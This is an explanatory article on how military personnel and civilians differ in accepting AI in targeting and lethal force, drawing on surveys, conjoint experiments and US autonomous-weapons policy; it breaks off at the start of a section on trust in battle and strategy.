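# Military and civilian attitudes toward delegating force to AI

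## What is being delegated, and whose opinions are compared?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find and rank targets and, in a few weapons, to attack them without human approval. Delegating force means giving a machine anything from a small part of the decision to use violence, such as suggesting where to look, to the whole decision. Since the mid-2010s, pollsters and academics have asked military personnel and civilians how much of that decision they would delegate. It is hard to check the common assumption that the two groups answer differently, because few studies ask both the same question and "military AI" covers very different things.

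### From detection to strike

Soldiers call the sequence of steps in an attack the kill chain. Suppose a drone films a column of trucks behind enemy lines. People or machines have to notice the trucks (detection), work out that they carry fuel for tanks and not for a town's petrol stations (identification), and propose hitting them before other targets, with a particular weapon (recommendation). An officer, often with a military lawyer at hand, decides whether the attack is lawful and worth the likely harm to civilians (approval). Then a missile flies to the trucks (strike).

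Software can take over detection, identification and recommendation, and already does so on a large scale. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that during the 2026 war with Iran, AI tools sifted satellite and signals data and flagged potential targets for American commanders. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in a sworn declaration that AI helped the military hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours (Task & Purpose, *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*). That is about one target every three minutes. The Pentagon maintains that people made every decision to kill.

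Machines can take over approval too, and the usual vocabulary sorts systems by what happens at that step.

| Arrangement | What the machine does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Analyses data and recommends targets or actions | Accepts or rejects the advice | The software that flagged targets in Iran |
| Human in the loop | Finds and tracks a target, then waits | Approves each attack | Anduril's Altius drone, as its maker described its use in 2023 |
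| Human on the loop | Selects and attacks targets | Watches, and can stop it | A ship's automatic defence against incoming missiles |
| Full autonomy | Selects and attacks targets | Switches it on | Israel's Harpy drone, which has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s |

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs autonomous weapons in the American armed forces, defines them as weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. This definition includes on-the-loop systems, which a human can stop but which need no further input to attack. If a pollster asks about "autonomous weapons" without saying whether anyone can stop them, each respondent has to assume one or the other.

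The directive's term "semi-autonomous weapon" roughly corresponds to a human in the loop, though the human may do little. Such a weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and home in. The operator only has to choose the targets, and may choose a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hard case in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that has scattered by the time they arrive. The directive doesn't make clear whether the commander chose the individual tanks that the drones then hunt down.

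A weapon's autonomy depends as much on its operators' orders as on its engineering. Anduril has marketed the Altius as a drone that can run a whole mission under the supervision of an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said that in practice the operator makes the final decision on each target. Changing that procedure would be enough to move the same aircraft up a level of autonomy.

American policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the directive's 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in the policy. Yet a Pentagon official told CNN in 2026 that a human operator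 had always been in the loop. If officials use the phrase this loosely, survey respondents probably do too.

Many critics of these weapons demand meaningful human control, which requires more than a person's formal approval of each use of force. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) write in *Beyond Killer Robots* that the person must understand what the system is doing, follow it in real time, be able to intervene, and bear responsibility for the result.

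Speed is the main obstacle to human checking. The Pentagon's Maven targeting system went from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once it included large language models, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose reporting GZERO Media (2026) summarised. One officer checking 5,000 targets around the clock would have about 17 seconds for each. Many officers share the work, but Manson argues that the ability to cross-check is still eroding. A 2026 article on The Cove, an Australian Army forum, describes a commander with ninety seconds to judge recommendations from software that the commander did not build and cannot fully audit. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses before the US Congress made a similar complaint in September 2026.

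There is also no agreement on what the phrase requires. It could restate what the law of war already requires of any weapon, or it could add a requirement that applies even to weapons that fully comply with that law. Millar and Moon, in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, set out both readings and argue that public opinion should help settle the question. That makes the phrase awkward to use in a questionnaire, because respondents would be judging a standard with no agreed meaning.

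### Advice to a general

Besides helping to choose targets, AI can advise a commander on whether to advance, wait, or answer a limited attack with a bigger one. *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines such tools at the operational level of war, where commanders must combine a lot of information quickly. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) describe this side of military decision-making as largely untapped by AI.

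Using AI in command differs from using it in targeting in ways that ought to affect people's answers. After a strike, investigators can often establish whether the target was correctly identified. Nobody can rerun a crisis to learn whether restraint would have worked, so bad advice about escalation is harder to recognise, even afterwards. In command, a person also still gives the order, so the concern is how that person treats the advice. They may follow it when it is wrong (automation bias) or reject it when it is right (algorithm aversion). An officer could welcome software that sorts satellite images but oppose using AI to advise on whether to widen a war.

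The rules also treat the two kinds of delegation differently. The American directive covers weapons but not software that generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways regard this gap as a neglected source of risk. A bill in the House of Representatives would extend the directive to target selection and mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* (2026).

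### Whose opinions?

In research on these attitudes, "practitioner" means anyone serving or training to serve in the armed forces, which includes people whose roles differ widely. Enlisted soldiers work beside the machines and take the physical risk. Conscripts do the same but didn't choose to join, so their views are probably closer than volunteers' views to those of other young people. Majors and colonels plan operations and staff the targeting cells. Generals and admirals are accountable for the results and have a say in what their services buy.

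Cadets, who are training to become officers, are the easiest to survey because an instructor can email a whole course. At West Point, the US Army's academy, cadets differ from other students because they have gone through basic training, take classes on warfighting and receive some instruction in AI. But most have never commanded troops in combat, approved a strike or faced an inquiry over one. Only a small and heavily selected minority will become generals, and that will be decades from now. Cadets' answers are therefore decent evidence about the next generation of lieutenants but weak evidence about the people who decide today.

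Civilian staff in a defence ministry fit neither side of the usual military-civilian comparison. They write requirements, manage budgets and negotiate treaties, but they don't fight and aren't subject to military discipline. Yet they may see classified test results that the public never sees, their careers can depend on the programmes they run, and some are former officers. Counting them in either group would shift that group's average. Engineers are another separate case. They know how AI systems fail but usually not how a brigade fights, and some work for the companies that sell the weapons.

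The general public is the largest group and the easiest for pollsters to reach. Jungherr and colleagues had the polling firm Ipsos survey 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026. If each country's sample were perfectly random, its percentages would have a margin of error of about three points.

Long before AI, scholars expected military officers and civilians to disagree. Samuel Huntington argued in 1957 that the liberal values of American society clashed with the conservative outlook of its officers, and scholars have since called the distance between the two groups the civil-military gap. In the 1990s Richard Kohn and Thomas Ricks argued that the all-volunteer force widened the gap by drawing too heavily on conservative parts of society. Much of the evidence came from disputes between elites, such as the one between General Colin Powell and the diplomat Madeleine Albright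 over when to use force. These disputes help explain policy, because elites make it, but they are rather weak evidence of how officers differ from ordinary citizens.

In *Is There a Public–Military Gap in the United States?*, Zwald and Berejikian (2022) asked 470 active-duty officers and a representative sample of the public about military force, America's role abroad and future wars. The results supported part of Huntington's account, but they also included differences that did not fit it. This is a reason not to assume that officers will be keener than civilians on any new weapon.

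### How to read the answers

An attitude gap is the difference between two groups' answers to the same question. Researchers report it in percentage points or in points on a scale, and either measure can mislead.

Poll results depend on the alternatives respondents are given. In a 2015 poll by the Open Roboethics Institute, 71% of respondents preferred that their country wage war with remotely operated weapons rather than autonomous ones, according to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025). The question forced a choice between the two, so the 71% may include people who would also have accepted autonomous weapons.

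Averages can also hide disagreement. Jungherr and colleagues asked how appropriate each use of AI was, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). An average of 4 could mean that everyone answered 4 or that the public split evenly between 1 and 7. Averages alone also don't show how much two groups overlap. If officers averaged 5.0 and civilians 4.5, and answers in each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, a randomly chosen officer would score higher than a randomly chosen civilian only about six times in ten. The gap may be real, but it would be misleading to describe the two groups as holding opposite views.

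Two groups may also use the same scale differently. Jungherr and colleagues tested for this across their nine countries and found that they could compare averages directly only when they scored lethal and non-lethal uses separately. Soldiers and civilians could easily differ in the same way, if a soldier reads "appropriate" as "within the rules" and a civilian reads it as "right".

A survey experiment randomly assigns respondents different versions of a text, so the researcher can attribute differences in their answers to the wording. In 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter ran one in which some Americans read about "robotic weapons" and "fully autonomous weapons", and others about "lethal robots" and "killer robots". Millar and Moon report that the wording made no difference to the results, although people often blame the "killer robots" label for public hostility to these weapons.

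A conjoint experiment varies many features of a scenario at once. Respondents might compare pairs of imaginary weapons that differ at random in accuracy, expected civilian deaths and whether a person approves each shot. If they pick the weapons with human approval 60% of the time and those without it 40% of the time, the effect of approval is 20 percentage points. This measures how much human approval affects their choices, not what share of people would accept a weapon without it.

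*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares West Point cadets with the general public in a survey experiment. A course director emailed 529 cadets, and 236 of them (44.6%) completed the survey. The sample is self-selected, so those who answered may care more about AI, or like it more, than those who didn't. Suppose 60% of the 236 favoured some use of AI. The true share among all 529 would be 27% if every cadet who didn't respond opposed it, and 82% if they all favoured it. Either extreme is very unlikely, but the 236 answers can't show where the true share falls between them. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison between versions of a scenario within the sample, but it does not make the sample typical of cadets, let alone of the army.

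These problems accumulate when someone measures the gap between officers and the public by comparing two separate surveys. Differences in wording alone can invalidate the comparison. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked people in twenty countries whether they approved of American drone strikes on "extremists" in countries such as Pakistan. Carpenter asked how people felt about a trend towards fully autonomous weapons in war. In 2015 Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, asked whether the United States should develop autonomous weapons, and in some versions added that they would protect American troops better than the alternatives.

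Millar and Moon argue that questions like Pew's mostly measure feelings about extremists and American foreign policy. Their example is an invented device, the "phased cyclotron". People can say whether the government should use phased cyclotrons against terrorism without any idea of what one is. Carpenter objected that Horowitz's scenarios described only the advantages of autonomous weapons. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, support rises when a question presents the weapons as necessary or adds that other countries are building them.

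Even careful questionnaires use the same labels for different things. Jungherr and colleagues classify "AI systems make suggestions for attack options" during combat as a case with a human in the loop. The wording includes no human or approval, so by the definitions above it describes decision support. Their questions include no on-the-loop case. A survey of officers with a question about approving each attack would use the same label but measure something else.

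So imagine that 60% of officers approve of "AI-assisted targeting" in one survey and 35% of the public approve of "autonomous weapons" in another. The difference of 25 points is a sum:

difference = gap between the groups + effect of wording + effect of date + effect of who replied

One known number is not enough to determine four unknown ones, so the group gap could be 25 points, zero, or in the opposite direction. Asking both groups the same questions removes only the effect of wording. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares cadets surveyed in 2025 with members of the public surveyed in 2022, and ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Part of any difference could therefore be due to the time between surveys rather than military affiliation.

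## What uses of military AI do civilians accept?

Civilians mostly accept armed forces using AI to gather information and recommend actions, and they are least comfortable with a machine that kills without human approval. Jungherr and colleagues found this pattern in all nine countries they surveyed. American pollsters who ask blunter questions get more hostile answers. A 2022 experiment suggests that much of the hostility depends on how often people expect the machine to hit the wrong target.

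### Six uses in nine countries

Between 28 January and 2 March 2026, Ipsos surveyed internet-using adults in the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain and five EU countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain). Respondents rated six short descriptions of military AI, three of which involve lethal force, on the 1-to-7 appropriateness scale. In each group of three, the AI supplies information in the first description, recommends an action in the second and acts by itself in the third.

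The table gives average ratings in four of the countries, along with the plain average of all nine national figures.

| What the AI does | Nine countries | China | United States | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.27 | 5.50 | 5.22 | 5.33 | 5.08 |
| Recommends safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 5.47 | 5.15 | 5.10 | 4.94 |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | 5.10 | 5.52 | 4.99 | 4.91 | 4.71 |
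| Identifies potential targets for future air strikes | 5.05 | 5.41 | 4.85 | 4.92 | 4.67 |
| Suggests attack options during combat | 4.92 | 5.40 | 4.83 | 4.80 | 4.45 |
| Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | 4.51 | 4.98 | 4.31 | 4.15 | 3.89 |

The first five uses scored within 0.35 points of each other. The sixth, fully autonomous lethal force, scored 0.42 points below the fifth and came last in every country. This gap was largest in Germany (0.65) and smallest in Taiwan (0.22).

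Lethality alone had little effect on ratings. Respondents rated AI that picks out targets for air strikes almost as highly as AI that jams radios. In every country, the three non-lethal uses together scored higher than the three lethal ones, and the difference was statistically significant. But excluding the autonomous weapon cuts that difference nearly in half, from 0.35 points to 0.19.

Each combination of lethality and automation has only one example, so the ratings can't clearly show what people were reacting to. Finding supply routes counts as non-lethal here, though armies often bomb the supply routes they find. Recommending evacuation routes saves lives, which may have raised its rating regardless of what people think of AI advice.

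### How accepting is "above the midpoint"?

Jungherr and colleagues write that average support for every use in every country exceeds the scale's midpoint, which they give as 3.5. The scale runs from 1 to 7, so its midpoint is 4, and the British average of 3.89 for the autonomous weapon is below it. Later in the same paper, they treat that average as below the midpoint.

The slip affects only one of the 54 national averages, so the general finding of qualified acceptance still holds. For Britain, though, it is the difference between mild approval and mild disapproval of autonomous lethal force. Even mild disapproval may be too strong a description, because with 767 British ratings and a standard deviation of 1.94, the margin of error runs from about 3.75 to 4.03. The safest reading is that the British were split. Germany's average of 4.15 is barely favourable.

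The British average was near 4, but the standard deviation was almost 2.0, which is what an even spread over all seven answers would give. In China it was 1.43. Many British respondents therefore probably found the weapon quite unacceptable, while many others saw little wrong with it.

The share of respondents who chose "cannot assess" instead of giving a rating ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. Only 674 of the 1,000 French respondents rated the autonomous weapon. People who rated none of the six uses were more often older, female and less educated, and they objected more strongly to lethal autonomy on principle. The averages in the table, which leave these people out, probably overstate acceptance of military AI a little. The researchers' main conclusions were much the same whether they filled in the missing answers with statistical estimates or dropped everyone who had rated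 nothing.

The description of the autonomous weapon matters more. It presented a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units" on a battlefield, and didn't mention civilians, towns or a first strike. People could reasonably have pictured something like the missile defences navies already use on ships. An autonomous weapon that targets people in a city would presumably score worse, though nobody knows by how much. If even the defensive version comes last everywhere, the ranking probably holds, but 4.51 is a poor guide to how people feel about autonomous weapons in general.

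The choice of countries also limits the results, which don't cover Ukraine, Russia, Israel, India, Japan, South Korea or Turkey. Civilians under bombardment might welcome any weapon that shortens the war, or they might be more wary of AI weapons because they have seen what targeting errors do.

### Who accepts military AI?

To see which attitudes go with acceptance, Jungherr and colleagues averaged the six ratings into an index and ran a regression. The regression estimates the difference in index scores between two people who are one point apart on one attitude but match on everything else in the model.

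The strongest predictor of support for military AI was belief in AI's benefits outside war. The researchers asked whether AI would bring economic growth, help governments plan, help political parties communicate with voters and help humanity deal with existential threats. Each extra point of agreement went with 0.45 points more support for military AI. Hawkishness, a general readiness to see military force as necessary and legitimate, came second at 0.17. Other things being equal, the model predicts that two people three points apart on the benefits of AI will differ by about 1.35 points in support for military AI, compared with about half a point for the same difference in hawkishness.

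The researchers also expected a third attitude, principled opposition to lethal autonomy, to matter. They measured it by asking whether machines should ever decide over life and death without human control, whether autonomous weapons violate basic ethical norms, and whether using them is morally unacceptable. Its coefficient on the whole index was -0.01, effectively zero.

That near-zero result is less informative than it seems, because five of the six uses involve no machine that kills on its own. For the autonomous weapon alone, people one standard deviation above average in principled opposition gave ratings 0.17 points lower, compared with 0.02 for the whole index. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves a little less weight, but the result makes sense because people can object to autonomous weapons without objecting to satellite analysis. Even for this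 weapon, the difference associated with enthusiasm for AI was about four times as large (0.74).

People easily agree with the principle that machines should never decide over life and death without human control, and then set it aside. National averages for agreement ran from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany, close to the top of the scale. Yet Spanish respondents, who averaged 6.09, gave the autonomous weapon 4.87. They may have thought that a person who switches on a defence system controls it, destroying "enemy units" may not have sounded like killing people, or a noble principle may simply be easy to agree with. Agreeing with the principle is therefore weak evidence that someone would reject a particular weapon.

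Contrary to the researchers' predictions, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI (0.10), as were people with more confidence in the international order (also 0.10). To explain the first result, Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents fear AI because it is powerful, and want their own country to have it for the same reason. *AI on the Battlefield* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) tests a related idea about external threats. Both results could also arise because some people choose high numbers for almost any statement, which would create small positive links between unrelated answers and could hide part of the effect of principled opposition.

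Older people and men were slightly more accepting. People with a master's degree or higher scored no differently on the index but rated the autonomous weapon 0.14 points lower.

Only about 5% of the variation in the index lies between countries, and the rest is between people in the same country. A country's average typically differs from the overall average by about 0.3 scale points, while a person typically differs from their own country's average by about 1.25. Roughly half of the variation between countries disappears once the model accounts for attitudes such as optimism about AI and hawkishness. Chinese respondents, for example, score higher partly because more of them think AI is good for society. Distrust of Russia is associated with slightly more support in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, as is trust in the United States among Americans and the British. These differences are only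 around 0.05 points for each point of trust.

These results don't show that enthusiasm for AI causes people to accept its military use. Each person answered the survey only once, and something else, such as a general trust in authorities or technology, could explain both answers. Jungherr and colleagues list several earlier studies that also suggest general views of AI carry over into particular uses, including Lillemäe, Talves and Wagner's study of Estonia, *Public Perception of Military AI in the Context of Techno-Optimistic Society* (2025).

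Wagner reached a stricter conclusion in a related European Union study of unmanned ground vehicles, which the Estonian Military Academy led with Austrian and Norwegian researchers. Most civilians would accept self-driving military vehicles only if a human controlled them at all times, according to Research in Estonia's *Most people yet to accept driverless military robots, study shows* (2022). Constant control is stricter than approval of each attack because it would rule out letting the vehicle drive itself between attacks. Respondents in the nine-country survey accepted jamming drones that an AI controls much more readily. The difference may be partly because the vehicles in the earlier study could carry weapons, and partly because the studies were years apart.

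### "Never" or "not yet"?

People can oppose autonomous weapons because they think a machine should never decide to kill, or because they think today's machines make too many mistakes. The second group may change their minds if the machines improve, but polls that only count opponents don't show how large that group is.

Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed*, split the question in two. They ask whether a person holds their view as a moral conviction, and whether it concerns what the weapon inherently is or what happens when someone uses it. Combining the answers gives four ways of reasoning:

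- A pacifist minister might be morally certain that no machine may take a life, however accurate it is.
- A human rights lawyer might be just as certain that sparing civilians comes first, and so oppose an inaccurate autonomous weapon and feel obliged to support an accurate one.
- Someone else might find killer robots creepy without feeling strongly about it.
- A taxpayer might simply doubt that the things work.

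Moral convictions about outcomes can change when the outcomes do, although campaigners and pollsters tend to treat moral opposition to military AI as fixed. Horowitz and Maxey surveyed Americans in two rounds of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey. They found that moral conviction was common, that opponents had varied reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. In a 2020 draft, they had already suggested that public attitudes might reflect uncertainty about effectiveness as much as moral qualms.

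In *Algorithmic Aversion*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) tested how much accuracy affects people's views. In June 2022 they gave 999 American adults a story in which the United States has joined a UN-mandated force fighting Boko Haram in Nigeria. Intelligence points to an insurgent training camp in a village. The commander can send a drone whose human pilot picks the target or one that uses a computer program to pick it. All participants read that the strike might kill civilians by mistake.

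The researchers then randomly split the respondents into five groups. A control group read nothing more. One group read that data from previous operations showed the two drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. Another read that the data showed the piloted drone was somewhat more likely to do so, and another that it was much more likely. The fifth group read that the risks were equal and that officers would answer for any unlawful killing.

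In the control group, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. Telling participants that the risks were equal doubled the odds of choosing it, and telling them that the piloted drone was somewhat riskier raised those odds another tenfold. Applied to the 7% baseline, these changes imply that roughly 13% chose the autonomous drone when the risks were equal and about 60% when the piloted drone was somewhat riskier. Making the piloted drone much riskier raised the figure only to about two thirds, an increase that could be due to chance.

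Those are large shifts for a sentence or two of text. The researchers found a likely reason for the low starting point. They asked a separate sample of 300 Americans to guess how often each drone would hit the wrong target. The average guess was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. People who hear nothing about accuracy seem to assume that the autonomous drone is less accurate. Participants who explained their choice in their own words often said the same, for example that AI was not yet advanced enough to tell targets apart.

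Accuracy did not fully explain the preference for the piloted drone. Respondents who guessed that the two drones were equally risky still tended to prefer the piloted one. About a third of those who read that the piloted drone was much more likely to kill civilians chose it anyway. Some of them presumably hold the minister's view, and some may not have believed the numbers.

Accountability and human dignity, two familiar arguments against autonomous weapons, influenced people's choices less than accuracy did. Promising that officers would answer for unlawful deaths had no detectable effect. In another sample of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable when an autonomous drone killed civilians, but they were no less willing to use one. Concern for human dignity had some effect. A month later, 836 of the original participants answered follow-up questions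 that measured this concern, such as whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans. Those with stronger concerns were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many seemed willing to set those concerns aside when it was the safer choice. In the sample of 1,037, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a human and by a computer program, although 41% thought killing by computer program was less ethical.

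The experiment probably exaggerates how easily opinion would change in practice. Participants had to pick one drone, so choosing the autonomous one does not mean they found it acceptable. They also received a clear comparison of error rates, which real armed forces seldom publish and critics would dispute. When a scenario gives few other details, one striking number can easily determine people's choice. The participants came from an online platform whose users tend to be younger, more liberal and better educated than other Americans. The researchers set quotas for sex and party, but the sample still differed from the population in education and party.

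People might also have approved more readily because the targets were insurgents. Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann tested this in a later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China by making the enemy either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* reports that the type of enemy made no significant difference. Information about errors affected people's views similarly in all four countries, and Chinese respondents were more supportive overall, as they were in the nine-country survey.

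These experiments may also help explain why optimism about AI predicts responses so strongly in the nine-country survey. The survey gave no error rate for the autonomous weapon, so respondents had to assume one. People who think AI will help governments plan and economies grow probably imagine a machine that makes fewer mistakes. If so, part of the 0.74 for AI benefits on that item reflects beliefs about accuracy. Nobody has tested this directly, but adding error rates to the same six descriptions would be an easy way to do it.

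### Why American polls look more hostile

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March 2026 telephone survey of a random sample of 1,397 American adults, in which 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. Respondents were split on AI surveillance for security purposes, with 45% in favour and 44% against.

This is hard to reconcile with the nine-country survey, where Americans gave AI that identifies potential targets an average rating of 4.85 out of 7. If 51% of a sample chose 3 or lower, the average could be at most 4.96, and that would require all of them to choose 3 and everyone else to choose 7. Real answers don't split that way, so the two surveys must have measured different things or reached different people.

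Wording is the most obvious possible reason for the difference between the two polls. Software that "identifies potential targets" sounds like an assistant, while a military "using AI to select" targets sounds as if it has handed over the decision. Quinnipiac also phoned people at random, whereas Ipsos used a panel of people who had signed up for online surveys, and about a fifth of the Americans on that panel gave no rating for this use. Timing may also have mattered. Ipsos finished on 2 March and Quinnipiac began interviewing on 19 March. Between the two polls, on 4 March, the *Washington Post* reported on the central role of Anthropic's model Claude in the American campaign against Iran. The published figures are not enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

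In both surveys, older people were more accepting of military AI. Among Americans born between 1997 and 2008, 24% supported AI target selection and 69% opposed it, compared with 47% and 32% among those born before 1946. The difference was modest in the nine-country survey. Age therefore matters when comparing civilians with soldiers, many of whom are young.

Pollsters get the clearest majorities when they ask directly about human control. In a one-day survey in February 2026 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, 79% of Americans said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports 81% for both Democrats and Republicans. In the same survey, 75% said AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military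 decisions without human oversight.

At least 54% of respondents must have agreed with both statements, since 79% agreed with one and 75% with the other. So most Americans say both that a human should always decide and that autonomous weapons should wait for better technology. Strictly, someone who holds the first view has no reason to wait. But few people answer surveys with that much logical care, and the overlap means we can't assume that all of the 79% would reject an accurate autonomous weapon. Rosendorf and colleagues' results suggest that many of them would not.

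Some of these polls arose from a political dispute. The Pentagon had barred Anthropic's model after the company refused to allow its use for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports a Morning Consult survey of 2,200 adults, conducted from 6 to 8 March, during the dispute. The group campaigns on AI policy, and one of its vice-presidents had signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of the company. This doesn't make the result wrong, but support for "limits" is compatible with many positions, from a total ban to the Pentagon's existing directive.

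Quinnipiac University polled Americans about AI again in September 2026. The headline findings cover human survival, trust in AI companies and safety standards, but not military use. The most relevant finding is that 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing so. Keeping a human in the loop may not reassure the first group.

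In Quinnipiac polls, the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and was 53% in September. If optimism about AI causes people to accept its military use, American acceptance should have fallen over the same period. Testing that would require a pollster to ask an identical question about military AI every year.

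### The older campaign polls

For years the most widely quoted figures came from Ipsos polls commissioned by campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons. In January 2017, 56% of respondents in 23 countries opposed such weapons, and in the 2018 poll about 61% did. Opposition was strongest in Turkey (78%), South Korea (74%) and Hungary (74%), according to Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019). The nine-country survey includes none of these three countries, which may be one reason its respondents seem more accepting.

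Countries also ranked differently in the older polls. Amnesty International's *Public opposition to killer robots grows* reports opposition in 2018 at 60% in China, 54% in Britain and 52% in the United States. By 2026 the Chinese were among the most accepting of an autonomous weapon, and the British were the least accepting of the nine. Opinion may have shifted in eight years, but the 2018 polls also used a different question, about autonomous weapons without the defensive setting. The pattern by age has also reversed. In 2018 opposition rose with age and peaked at 68% among people aged 50 to 64. Only the difference between the sexes has persisted. In 2018, 26% of men and 18% of women favoured the weapons.

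Ipsos also asked opponents for their reasons. In 2018, 66% said that autonomous weapons would cross a moral line, and 54% said that they would be unaccountable. A 2020 poll produced almost the same numbers, and 42% of opponents also worried about technical failures. This ranking appears to contradict the drone experiment, where accuracy mattered most and responsibility hardly at all, but Ipsos gave people reasons to choose from. When Rosendorf and colleagues let participants answer in their own words, few mentioned responsibility and many mentioned mistakes. People readily endorse a moral objection when offered one. Their endorsement is useful to campaigners who want a treaty, but it is a weak guide to what they would accept if the weapons became more accurate.

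Rosendorf and colleagues also point out that pollsters often ask about autonomous weapons without describing any situation, so the answers may partly reflect a general pacifism. A pacifist who opposes autonomous drones may oppose piloted ones just as much. That person would be counted as an opponent of autonomy in a poll that asks only about autonomous weapons, but not in an experiment that offers a choice between two drones.

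## What uses of military AI do soldiers and officers accept?

In surveys from the United States, Australia and Finland, soldiers and officers are most comfortable with AI that gathers and analyses information, and least comfortable with AI that attacks on its own. In the most detailed experiment, senior American officers reacted far more strongly to the number of civilians a system harmed than to how much control a person had over it. Most of the evidence comes from officers and cadets who were students when they answered. The surveys asked different questions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

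### Nine features of an imaginary system

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, a US Army lieutenant colonel who teaches at the Army War College, ran a conjoint experiment with nearly one hundred officers studying there and at the Naval War College. The services will draw their future generals and admirals from officers like these. Most participants were between 36 and 55, and many had decades of service.

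Each officer had to imagine a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology against a peer adversary. The survey software then picked nine features of the technology at random:

- where it operates (on the ground, in the air or in space)
- its purpose (strikes, or tasks such as protection, intelligence collection and relaying communications)
- its precision (moderate, substantial or maximum)
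- its autonomy (manual, "mixed-initiative", which keeps some human control, or full)
- the number of civilian casualties, from two or fewer up to a thousand or more
- the number of American soldiers it saves
- its contribution to the mission (low, medium or high)
- its regulation (none, American or international)
- another country that uses it (China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel or Saudi Arabia)

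Each officer rated their trust in the technology from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), then rated eight more random versions. Lushenko used the more than 800 ratings to calculate the average trust in each option for each feature.

Lushenko (2026) reports these averages on a scale from 0 to 1 in *AI, trust, and the war room*. The table shows them converted back to the scale the officers used. Entries marked "about" combine his published averages and effects.

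| Feature | Less trusted version | More trusted version |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian casualties | Highest number: 2.9 | Two or fewer: about 4.1 |
| Precision | Moderate: 3.4 | Maximum: 3.8 |
| Autonomy | Full: 3.4 | Mixed: 3.7 |
| Regulation | None: about 3.3 | International: 3.7 |
| Purpose | Strikes: about 3.4 | Intelligence collection: 3.7 |
| Contribution to the mission | Medium: about 3.5 | High: 3.7 |

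Most of these averages show mild trust, although Lushenko describes the officers as sceptical of AI. The average fell below the scale's midpoint of 3 only at the highest level of civilian harm. Even fully autonomous systems averaged 3.4, though that figure covers systems that relay messages as well as systems that kill. When Lushenko looked at fully autonomous strikes separately, trust fell by about half a point, which probably leaves such weapons close to the midpoint.

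Civilian casualties moved trust by about 1.2 points, more than three times as much as autonomy did. Part of the reason is that the casualty figures covered a very wide range, and the effect would presumably have been smaller if the worst case had been fifty casualties. Still, the officers' comments suggest that they were comparing the number of people harmed with the number saved. One was willing to accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers, but distrusted any system that could harm a thousand or more civilians to save two soldiers.

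Officers trusted systems in which a person and a machine shared control more than manually operated ones. Some were still wary of autonomy. One wanted accuracy above 95% from any strike system that had no accountable human behind it. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but accepted that AI would be a big part of the future.

Officers trusted systems under American regulation almost exactly as much as those under international regulation (3.6 against 3.7), and the difference could easily be chance. They trusted systems less when there was no regulation at all. Lushenko nevertheless emphasises that international regulation raises trust. Neither where the system operated nor which other country used it made a clear difference. Some officers were less confident when China had the technology, because China might also have worked out how to defeat it.

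With so few respondents, the smaller effects are uncertain. The extra trust in systems used for protection, for example, is statistically significant only at the 10% level, rather than the usual 5%. Random assignment also produced some odd combinations, such as a communications relay that causes civilian casualties. But the officers were fairly consistent. Lushenko showed them one version twice, before and after the nine others, and their two answers agreed 87% of the time.

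### Trust in battle and trust in strategy

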